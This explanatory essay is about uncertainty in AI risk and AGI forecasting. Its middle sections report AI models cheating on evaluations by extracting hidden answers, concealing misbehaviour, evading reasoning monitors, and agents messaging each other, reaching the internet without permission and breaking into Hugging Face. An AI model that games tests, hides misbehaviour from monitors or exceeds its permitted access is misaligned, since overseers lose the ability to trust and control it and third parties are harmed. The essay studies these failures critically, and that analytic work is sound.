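Nobody yet has a complete explanation of how a large language model works. Some researchers also lack knowledge that their colleagues already have. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for this second kind of gap by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew various technical terms.

One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, a system can achieve hardly anything once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to avoid that. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the rest knew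 a little about it.

Experts who were less worried about catastrophe also tended to be less familiar with the term. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. When survey respondents read a short passage, which in most cases warned about the dangers of advanced technology, their opinions hardly changed.

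An expert can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence means. Instrumental convergence is an argument about future systems, and an expert can know it thoroughly and still reject it. About four in ten respondents also barely knew two standard machine learning concepts, and safety researchers knew these somewhat less well than the others did.

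The sample limits what these results can show. About 10% of the people invited took part, and people with an interest in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Around a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the survey. They were familiar with the terms and unusually worried, so this group could account for part of the correlation. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and the survey included no invented terms to detect people who claim to know more than they do.

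### "Cannot rule out"

AI companies now have to state in official documents what they don't know about their models, because their safety rules depend on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical, the highest level of danger in cybersecurity, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a broad instruction.

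On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached this level. By 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its wording was that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it believed Astra met the threshold.

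"Cannot rule out" is almost useless as a forecast, since someone who thought the chance was 3% could say it as honestly as someone who thought it was 90%. It works better as a rule for action. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some work on Astra while it tried to find the answer. Astra had a perfect score on an existing test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. It was reasonable for OpenAI to admit ignorance in August partly because it spent the next 25 days learning more.

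Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer clearly rule this out. Anthropic also rates, in words, the risk that a model might deliberately undermine the people using it. In February 2026 it rated this risk as "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. This is more informative than "cannot rule out" because it excludes a high risk, but readers could reasonably take it to mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Unless Anthropic said which numbers the words stand for, no one could use a record of such ratings to check whether it is calibrated.

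METR (2026) gave numbers for OpenAI's Sol and then told readers not to rely on them. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon at 50% success, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in that set-up, for instance by extracting the hidden answer to a task. The result depends on how one counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
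| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Quoting only the top row would repeat the physicists' mistake. Its range allows for chance variation in the results but not for doubt about how to treat cheating, and the other two estimates both fall outside it. METR called none of the figures robust, but it judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, which is one reason such a document might leave something out.

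### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both date what OpenAI had noticed, so readers can compare it with what OpenAI and METR were saying in public.

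| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages, and agents reaching the internet, without permission |
| 26 June | METR publishes its evaluation of Sol and calls OpenAI's detection of misbehaviour reassuring |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation and makes repairs, then resumes testing |
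| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the system card for GPT-5.6 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover the activity and connect it with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

OpenAI wrote in the system card that Sol had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. The attack two days later does not disprove this. Sol agents took part, but an internal model of similar size did most of the damage, and many agents pooled their discoveries. It is also debatable whether Hugging Face counted as a hardened target. But a reader of the card could easily have concluded that OpenAI's models could not yet carry out such an attack, and nothing in the card indicated that OpenAI was already testing a more dangerous model.

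METR's reassurance looks worse in hindsight. Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly, and OpenAI had caught it and told METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems, partly because OpenAI monitored internal use extensively. But the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the attack, and nobody can tell from the cases a company has caught how many it has missed. METR had recognised the general problem, and warned that without deep access to a company's systems, nobody could confirm that models weren't learning to evade monitoring.

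OpenAI's failure was different because some of its staff had seen the warning signs six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled the July investigation did not know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant. The danger was an unknown unknown to those leaders, although the team that had seen it in May knew at least part of it. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

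The company also says its current monitors would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but its investigators had already used what they learned from last summer's attack to improve their monitoring of this kind of behaviour. The monitors may do less well on future attacks.

### Fewer warnings

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. This may not mean that Astra behaved better. The same document says that Astra's written reasoning, which the monitors read, is less likely to contain incriminating information, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to try. To take hypothetical figures, if the monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, they would flag Astra half as often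 even if both models behaved equally badly. Nobody outside OpenAI can supply the real percentages. METR had said in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour might make it more worried.

OpenAI does have evidence based on what the models did rather than what they wrote. It gave them very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many tests there were. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in n independent trials, one can be about 95% sure that its rate is below 3/n, which is 3% for a hundred trials. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, and METR had found Sol reasoning about its evaluation. On balance, the tests favour OpenAI's view that Astra is better behaved, and they support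 it more strongly than the fall in flags alone does. OpenAI says it is still investigating what the loss of visibility means.

### Whether deep learning breeds overconfidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, think that deep learning researchers are overconfident partly because of their field's culture. In an essay from about 2022, they say its central belief is that the same methods will solve any new problem, given enough examples. Researchers who believe this pay little attention to how problems differ, or to what doctors and social workers know about their own jobs. Many also remember decades in which outsiders wrongly dismissed neural networks, so they tend to dismiss sceptics. The field's early commercial successes were in advertising and recommending products, where mistakes did little harm, so researchers learned to call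 a problem solved once a test score was high enough.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists fits this account very well, but other evidence fits it less well. Machine-learning experts badly overestimated how much AI would speed up programmers in METR's trial, but so did economists, who were not trained in the same culture. On set forecasting questions about test scores, AI specialists have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on their own experience of the field, and had to correct one claim drawn from it. They had written that leading researchers were surprised to hear that AI struggles to predict the future. They later explained that the researchers already knew this and were surprised by how low the accuracy was.

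AI researchers also admit ignorance in public far more often than the essay suggests. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and few people in the field would disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor object to predictions about what AI will do in the world, so this does not refute them. A researcher can admit to not knowing how a model works internally and still be far too sure that it will replace radiologists. Some admissions also do the speaker little harm, or even help to sell a product, since a company that says it cannot rule out dangerous abilities implies that its model is powerful. OpenAI's statement about Astra deserves more credit because the company delayed parts of the model's development and release as a result.

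To find out whether the culture is to blame, someone would have to ask deep learning researchers and comparable experts from other fields to give probabilities on the same questions about AI at work, then score both groups' answers.

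## Reasoning about gaps nobody has named

Nobody can tell by rereading a list of unsolved problems whether it is complete. But a person can know that something is missing without knowing what it is. Someone who has written a long book, for example, can be nearly sure that it contains misprints, even though she has corrected every one she found.

Economists have studied this distinction because people who sign contracts have to allow for events they cannot foresee. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give an example from a colleague named Hart, who planned his house without foreseeing that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wanted. He did not know about the regulations, and he did not know that he didn't know. Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that someone knows she is unaware of something, but unreasonable that she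 should be aware of exactly which event it is.

The usual mathematical model of knowledge starts from a complete list of the ways the world might be, and a person knows something if it is true in every case she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues prove that, under a few natural conditions, nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything, because the model requires people to understand the list better than an unaware person could. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes this, arguing that there are three notions of awareness and that standard models can represent two of them. Either way, a person cannot tell how large an unnamed gap is by inspecting her own list, so she needs other evidence, such as how often similar lists have proved incomplete.

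### Theories that scientists failed to think of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has assembled evidence of this kind for scientific theories. He summarises his argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (the shared name is a coincidence). In outline, it has four premises:

1. Scientists often accept a theory because the evidence supports it better than any rival they have thought of.
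2. This is a good reason to believe the theory only if they have not overlooked an equally good rival.
3. Scientists in virtually every field have repeatedly thought of only one or a few well-supported theories, while later scientists found radically different ones that the old evidence supported just as well.
4. Today's scientists are probably not much better at thinking of every serious possibility.

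If all four are true, today's best theories probably have equally well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of. One of Stanford's examples of the historical pattern is the move from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then Newton's, then modern mechanics. The evidence available when each theory dominated also supported its successors. He argues that scientists had not yet thought of those successors, rather than having considered and rejected them.

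An older argument for humility is that many successful theories turned out to be false. Defenders of modern physics can reply that its theories predict far more, and more precisely, than the old ones did. Stanford thinks his version is harder to answer because it concerns scientists' imagination, and today's physicists are not obviously more imaginative than Newton.

The main reply, from Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber, is that even if individual scientists are no more inventive than before, a much larger and better-connected community may think of more alternatives. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, accepts that scientific communities have grown and are better organised, but argues that they have become more likely to overlook radical alternatives. Until the mid-nineteenth century, most scientists were amateurs who could pursue eccentric ideas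 without risking their income. Professional scientists depend on their colleagues' opinions for their jobs and, since the Second World War, for their grants. Stanford cites an experiment in which referees gave a manuscript's methods higher ratings if its theoretical perspective presumably matched their own. Better communication may not help either, because in Kevin Zollman's models of idealised communities it makes scientists agree sooner but also makes them more likely to settle on a mistaken view too early.

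This evidence shows that scientists are under pressure to conform, but it cannot show that the problem has grown, because it doesn't include a comparison of how many good theories scientists overlooked in each era. Stanford's original conclusion doesn't depend on the problem having grown. To refute it, his critics would have to show that today's scientists overlook almost no good theories, and the larger size of the scientific community is weak evidence of that.

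Another critic, Philip Kitcher, wants to see an actual rival before doubting a theory. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) argues that history doesn't provide evidence of overlooked alternatives in particular domains of science, but that believers in current theories still have to show such alternatives are unlikely. The study of intelligence is one such domain, and the history of mechanics is only indirect evidence about it.

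Stanford's argument also concerns fundamental theories, and AI companies may not need a correct theory of intelligence to build AGI. Engineers built useful steam engines while physicists still believed that heat was a fluid. The argument gives reason to expect that scientists will replace some current theories of memory or learning, but anyone who uses it to argue that AGI is far off must also show that engineers cannot build AGI without a correct theory.

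### "None of the above"

Researchers can allow for missing theories by adding "none of the above" to the list and giving it a probability. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis, which *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes as the hypothesis that all available theories are false. Anyone who divides 100% among the theories she can name has given the catch-all a probability of zero. *The "catch-all" factor* (2015) reproduces a 1962 exchange in which the statistician George Barnard raised this problem with Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Barnard did not believe that anyone could ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

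A person can guess at a starting probability for the catch-all, but revising it is harder. Bayes's rule gives

P(catch-all | evidence) = P(evidence | catch-all) × P(catch-all) / P(evidence)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a researcher gives her named theories 90% together and the catch-all 10%. She then gets a result that had only a 1% chance of occurring if one of the named theories was true. To revise her estimate, she needs the chance of this result if none of them was true. But "some other theory" makes no predictions. If she puts that chance at 1% as well, the catch-all stays at 10%. If she puts it at 50%, the catch-all rises to

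(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 85%

She cannot determine from the experiment which figure to use. A researcher surprised by what a new AI model can do faces the same difficulty. Her theories of how such models work did not predict it, but she cannot say how strongly it supports a theory she has not thought of.

People also tend to assign too little probability to the catch-all category. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people used diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. The diagrams grouped causes into branches, such as battery faults and fuel problems, and some versions left branches out. If people who see the full diagram blame three particular branches for 40 failures in 100, people who see a diagram without those branches should add about 40 to "all other problems". But participants were quite insensitive to what was missing. Russo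 and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also found that people failed to transfer the full probability of the missing branches to "all other problems".

The psychologists could measure this error because they had removed the branches themselves, whereas nobody knows which branches are missing from a diagram of what could delay AGI. Still, these experiments suggest that an allowance for "something else", like the 5% that Amodei reserved for an unpredictable world, may be too small.

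Economists have also worked out how a person could plan for discoveries she cannot describe. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) model how beliefs change when someone learns of a new possibility. Under their rule, a person who thought A twice as likely as B should still think so after hearing of C, whatever probability she gives to C. The rule is sensible unless C changes how she should read the evidence for A or B.

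Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, consider people who expect such discoveries. Their model uses a person's choices to derive how likely she thinks she is to discover an unknown consequence, and how good or bad she expects it to be, even though it may not exist. For example, a company that keeps money in reserve for no specific purpose may be showing that it expects surprises. The model explains how someone can act consistently on her awareness that she is unaware of things, but it doesn't give the actual probability of a surprise.

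### Allowing for a wrong model

Three simple methods can at least produce a rough number. One starts from the fact that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation and its assumptions are sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as

P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a model gives an event a 0.1% chance. There is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, and if it is, the event has a 20% chance of happening. The overall probability is

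0.001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 1.1%

This is eleven times the model's own figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

A reader who doubts the method should still make some correction. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that she should accept the model's 0.1% and a 10% chance that 1.1% is right, her estimate should be about 0.2%, twice the model's figure. Ord and colleagues make the same point about possible errors in their own paper.

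The correction is proportionally largest for tiny probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a black-hole disaster. Someone could hold that as an overall estimate only if they were almost perfectly certain that the argument behind it contained no mistake, and the history of error bars in physics gives little reason for such certainty.

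Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a mistake in an argument by considering its theory, model and calculations separately. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that left out radioactive heating, because radioactivity was still unknown. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

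An argument for the safety of an earlier collider in the United States used too narrow a model. It relied on the fact that similar collisions in nature had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if a collision had destroyed it. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so in this case the mistake had not hidden a serious danger.

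Records of past errors help set a minimum for the chance of a mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious flaws is presumably higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

Estimating how likely the event is if the argument fails is much harder, because it requires judging what the world is like when one's best account of it is wrong. In the example, lowering this estimate from 20% to 1% reduces the overall probability to about 0.15%, while raising it to 80% increases the overall probability to 4.1%.

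The method also assumes that one can judge how often similar arguments fail, and arguments about when AGI will arrive have almost no track record. But AI estimates are rarely tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster as "very far from tiny". When an argument already gives a moderately high probability, a small chance of error barely changes the result. Arguments about AI may have a large chance of error, though, and then the correction matters whatever probability the argument gives, and can raise or lower it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a projection of computing trends gives a 90% chance of AGI by a certain date, but has a 40% chance of omitting something essential, in which case the chance of AGI by that date is 30%. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66%.

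A second argument can reduce this uncertainty if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.25%. A later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Multiple forecasts of early AGI reduce the uncertainty less if they all depend on continued scaling.

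### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and checking how many of a second catch have tags. The method, called capture-recapture, also works for lists of problems. In an invented example, one expert lists 20 problems that AI still faces, and another lists 15 without seeing the first list. Six problems appear on both. The first expert therefore found 6 of the second expert's 15 problems, or 40%. If she found the same share of all the problems, the total is

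20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The two experts named 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different problems, so an estimated 21 remain unnamed and are unknown unknowns for this pair.

The calculation assumes that a problem on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. This is false if the experts have read the same papers. If this raises the overlap from 6 problems to 10, the estimated total falls to 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The experts have now named 25 problems, so only 5 seem to be missing, but that number is low merely because of their shared reading.

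Even experts who have never read the same paper tend to notice the same obvious problems. Say there are 100 problems, and 10 are so well known that every expert lists them. Each expert has a 10% chance of listing any one of the other 90. Two experts will then list about 19 problems each, with about 11 in common. The method gives an estimate of 19 × 19 / 11, or about 33, when the true number is 100.

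The estimate can also be too high. A neuroscientist and a chip designer might each stick to their own subject, so their lists would overlap less than two random lists would. Experts may also give one problem different names, as some of Cremer's interviewees probably did, and a researcher who doesn't notice will count it as two. In the original example, recognising only 4 of the 6 shared problems would raise the estimated total from 50 to 75. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If there are 50 problems, two independent lists of this length could easily share 4 or 8, which would give estimates of 75 or about 38.

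Both experts must also describe the same set of problems. Lists from 2019 and 2025 are unsuitable, because some gaps closed in between and others became visible. It is better to ask people with different training at the same time, and to agree on which entries match before calculating anything. If the two experts have read much of the same work, 50 is more plausibly a minimum than a best guess.

### Counting problems that come up once

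The statistician I. J. Good published another method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. It uses the number of items that have appeared only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new:

chance that the next mention is new ≈ problems mentioned once / all mentions

In another invented example, researchers interview experts about what AI lacks and record 100 mentions of problems. Twenty problems come up only once, so the chance that the next mention is of a new problem is about 20 / 100 = 20%.

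To see why, suppose we remove one of the 100 mentions at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It has a 20% chance of being new, because 20 of the 100 name a problem that nobody else mentioned. Further interviews will probably add little if almost every problem comes up repeatedly, but the researchers have stopped too early if half the mentions are of problems that come up only once.

The rule assumes that mentions are independent and that the next one comes from the same mix of people, answering the same question. Mentions in interviews usually aren't independent. Each expert names several related problems, so one unusual person can add a cluster that nobody else mentions. Researchers can partly correct for this by treating each expert's answers as a group and counting how many new problems each additional expert contributes. But if they have interviewed only machine-learning engineers,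 they learn little about how many new problems a psychologist would raise.

In AI, the estimate can also fall because a problem becomes fashionable. If a popular essay leads experts to mention one familiar problem another 100 times, the rule gives 20 / 200 = 10%. This may be the correct chance that the next mention will name a new problem, since experts are repeating themselves more. But nobody has found any of the missing problems, so the lower figure is no evidence that fewer remain.

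The percentage is also a share of future mentions, not of problems. A 20% chance of hearing a new one might come from a few dozen uncommon problems or from thousands of very rare ones. As with the two lists, different names for the same problem can distort the result. If 5 of the 20 problems that came up once turn out to be familiar problems under other names, the estimate falls to 15%.

### How much a missing item matters

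None of these methods can show how important a missing problem is. Comparing lists and counting single mentions both treat a minor inconvenience and a barrier to AGI as one item each. A problem that few people mention may still be important, since experts tend to mention what they have read or worked on. The formula for a wrong model accounts for the consequences of an error, but only through the 20% that the user has to supply.

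The two counting methods also miss problems that nobody can notice yet. In 2019, for example, nobody could have noticed that AI agents have trouble staying on course for days.

Researchers could get some idea of how important the unnamed gaps are by recording how much each newly named problem changes experts' forecasts. If the last twenty changed them very little, the next one probably will too. But twenty minor problems are weak evidence against a rare and serious one. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test, left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15, mostly because of the lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

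## What admitted ignorance implies for forecasts of AI

Almost everyone who studies intelligence admits that the field is missing something important, but they disagree about what this implies. Some infer that AGI is far off, some that it could arrive without warning, and some that nobody should base decisions on a forecast.

### What epistemic humility requires

Epistemic humility means holding and acting on beliefs while taking into account how they might be wrong or incomplete. A forecaster can be both humble and highly confident, because a calibrated forecast of 95% already allows for error. She can also reject the majority view, because she may have seen something the majority missed. Refusing to forecast doesn't make anyone humbler. A minister who declines to guess when AGI will arrive but signs a 30-year plan for training office workers is still acting on a guess, and others can't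 examine it because it is unstated.

People can show humility in what they build as well as in what they say. An engineer who does not know exactly how much weight a bridge will bear can add a safety margin and still promise that it will carry at least 30 tons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, uses a similar example in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes (Yudkowsky 2006). He thinks the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Not knowing how to make an AI friendly is not deadly in itself, he writes, if people are aware that they don't know.

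### "We do not understand intelligence, so AGI is far off"

This argument needs three premises: that nobody understands intelligence, that people cannot build what they do not understand, and that understanding intelligence will take decades. The first is easy to accept, given the record of failed explanations of brains and language models. The second usually goes unstated, and it is false as a general rule. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Yudkowsky suggested in 2006 that researchers might create AI in a similar way, by accumulating working algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system. Researchers have since developed language models in much this way.

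A defender can reply that evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and that success with language models does not show that the same approach will reach AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of this view, in which today's designs may be unable to reach AGI or to invent the designs that could, so people would have to make the breakthroughs themselves.

AGI may be decades away, but ignorance about intelligence cannot support that forecast. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that to know AGI is decades away, one would have to know what is missing and how hard it is to get. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists several researchers who go further and hold that current methods are structurally incapable of general intelligence. They may have good reasons, but those reasons require some knowledge of intelligence,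 so they cannot also rest on the premise that nobody has any.

The argument also draws a conclusion about AGI from a fact about people. Yudkowsky's chapter borrows a warning about this from the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes. If a phenomenon seems mysterious to someone, that is a fact about the person's state of mind, not about the phenomenon.

Inventors have felt baffled shortly before succeeding. Yudkowsky recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts make this mistake. He accepts that people also said "fifty years" when flight really was decades off, but argues that not knowing how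 to do something feels much the same whether success is near or decades away.

Bafflement can still count for something. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts cannot see how to build a technology in 95% of cases where it is more than ten years away, and in 60% of cases where it is closer. Someone who gave a 30% chance to arrival within ten years, and then learns that the experts are baffled, should lower it to

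(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 21%

If experts were baffled in only 10% of the cases where the technology was close, the estimate would fall to about 4%. So the argument is strong only if experts can usually see how to build a technology during the decade before it arrives, and Wright and Fermi are reasons to doubt that they can.

### "We do not understand it, so AGI could come without warning"

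The same ignorance can support the opposite worry. If nobody knows which pieces are missing, nobody can recognise the last one, and every sign that AGI is close will be open to dispute. Yudkowsky compares such signs to smoke coming from under a door. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

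According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because everyone then knows that leaving won't look foolish. He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm, so people who wait for experts to agree before preparing will start too late.

Some later events fit this prediction. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers designed to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems can now do both, at least by ordinary standards, but experts still disagree about how far away AGI is.

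But AI researchers have measures that the physicists of 1939 lacked, such as the length of software task that a model can complete. These have risen publicly for years, which is a kind of warning. They help less if nobody measures the decisive ability, or if progress happens inside a company before outsiders can see it. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research so much that several years of progress take weeks or months, before the systems have much effect on the economy. The claim that there will be no agreed warning is therefore more plausible than the claim that there will be no warning at all.

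Neither claim supports confidence in an early date. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay explained why with a 20-sided die. Someone rolling it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before rolling the 1. If AGI had a constant one-in-20 chance of arriving each year, it would arrive without warning, but the chance of its arriving within five years would be only 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%, and there would be a 13% chance of waiting more than 40 years. With a one-in-100 chance each year, it would also arrive without warning, but the chance within five years would be about 5%, so the lack of warning does not indicate which yearly chance is right.

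Yudkowsky mostly respects this limit. He says in the essay that he does not mean AGI is imminent, and that no one, including him, can predict the future of AI in detail. In his earlier chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he makes a stronger claim about how abruptly AI will improve. He writes that he has no precisely confirmed theory to calculate with, but that sharp jumps in intelligence are "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". Ignorance is enough to support "possible", but the two stronger claims need evidence about how intelligence grows.

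### "Ignorance calls for a wide range of dates"

A forecaster who admits that she may be missing something can keep her best guess and widen the range around it. The latest figures from the Forecasting Research Institute show how wide that range can be. In spring 2026, the median expert on its panel gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The target is also slightly uncertain, because the survey question gave the institute's detailed definition of AGI, while a footnote to the announcement describes it as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

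The panel did not give a chance for 2030, but a curve fitted to its three dates can supply a rough one. A lognormal curve is a reasonable choice. It treats the logarithm of the waiting time as following a bell curve, so AGI cannot arrive in the past and late dates can stretch far into the future. Counted from 2026, the three dates are 13, 24 and 39 years away. In a lognormal curve the middle date must be the same multiple of the early one as the late one is of the middle one. Here the multiples are 1.85 and 1.63, so the curve can only come close. Taking √3 ≈ 1.73, because 39 is three times 13, gives quartiles of 2040, 2050 and 2068. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then

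σ = ln(√3) / 0.674 ≈ 0.81

because a quarter of a bell curve lies more than 0.674 standard deviations below its middle. The year 2030 is four years away, so

chance by 2030 = Φ(ln(4/24) / 0.81) ≈ 1.4%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

Suppose the experts' ranges leave out their disagreement with each other and should be about 1.4 times as wide. Multiplying σ by 1.4 roughly quadruples the chance of a date by 2030, to 5.8%, and raises the chance of a date after 2075 from 19% to 27%.

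The panel's dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, but the fitted curve puts 8% of its probability after that, or 16% when widened. If one cuts the curve off at 2100 and rescales it, widening hardly changes the chance of a date after 2075, which stays at about 12%. Widening then appears to strengthen only the case for early AGI.

This happens because the calculation omits the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Including it converts the panel's answers to overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. A lognormal curve with a median of 2057 and a σ of 1.03 passes very close to all four.

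| Fitted to | Spread | By 2030 | After 2075 or never | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dates only | As fitted | 1.4% | 19% | 8% |
| Three dates only | 1.4 times as wide | 5.8% | 27% | 16% |
| Three dates and the 80% | As fitted | 2.4% | 33% | 20% |
| Three dates and the 80% | 1.4 times as wide | 7.8% | 38% | 27% |

In the better fit, greater uncertainty raises the chance of AGI by 2030 by about five percentage points and the chance of no AGI this century by about seven. People who cite uncertainty to argue only for early dates, or only for late ones, are therefore leaving out one of its two effects. But the chance of AGI by 2030 grows more in proportion, from about one in 42 to one in 13, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare.

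None of these figures is precise. Even before any widening, the two fits' estimates for 2030 differ by nearly a factor of two, because they depend on the shape of the curve well before the earliest date the panel gave. The 80% and the dates are also medians of separate answers, so any single expert may not have given both. The factor of 1.4 may not suit this question either.

Critics can also object that an appeal to ignorance sets no limit on how much to widen a forecast range. If widening it by 1.4 is good, someone could ask for 3, and a wide enough range would be useless. This objection is fair when the amount is chosen by feel, but weaker when it comes from evidence, such as measured disagreement or how often earlier ranges failed.

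### "The probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy"

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument is about these estimates, not forecasts of AI's progress. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deducing it from a reliable theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement.

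Scientists can estimate the risk of asteroid strikes using good physics and records of thousands of small impacts, but there are no similar events and no good theory for estimating the risk of extinction caused by AI. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that even a careful count of deaths caused by AI so far would measure the danger of today's technology, not of the future systems that worry people.

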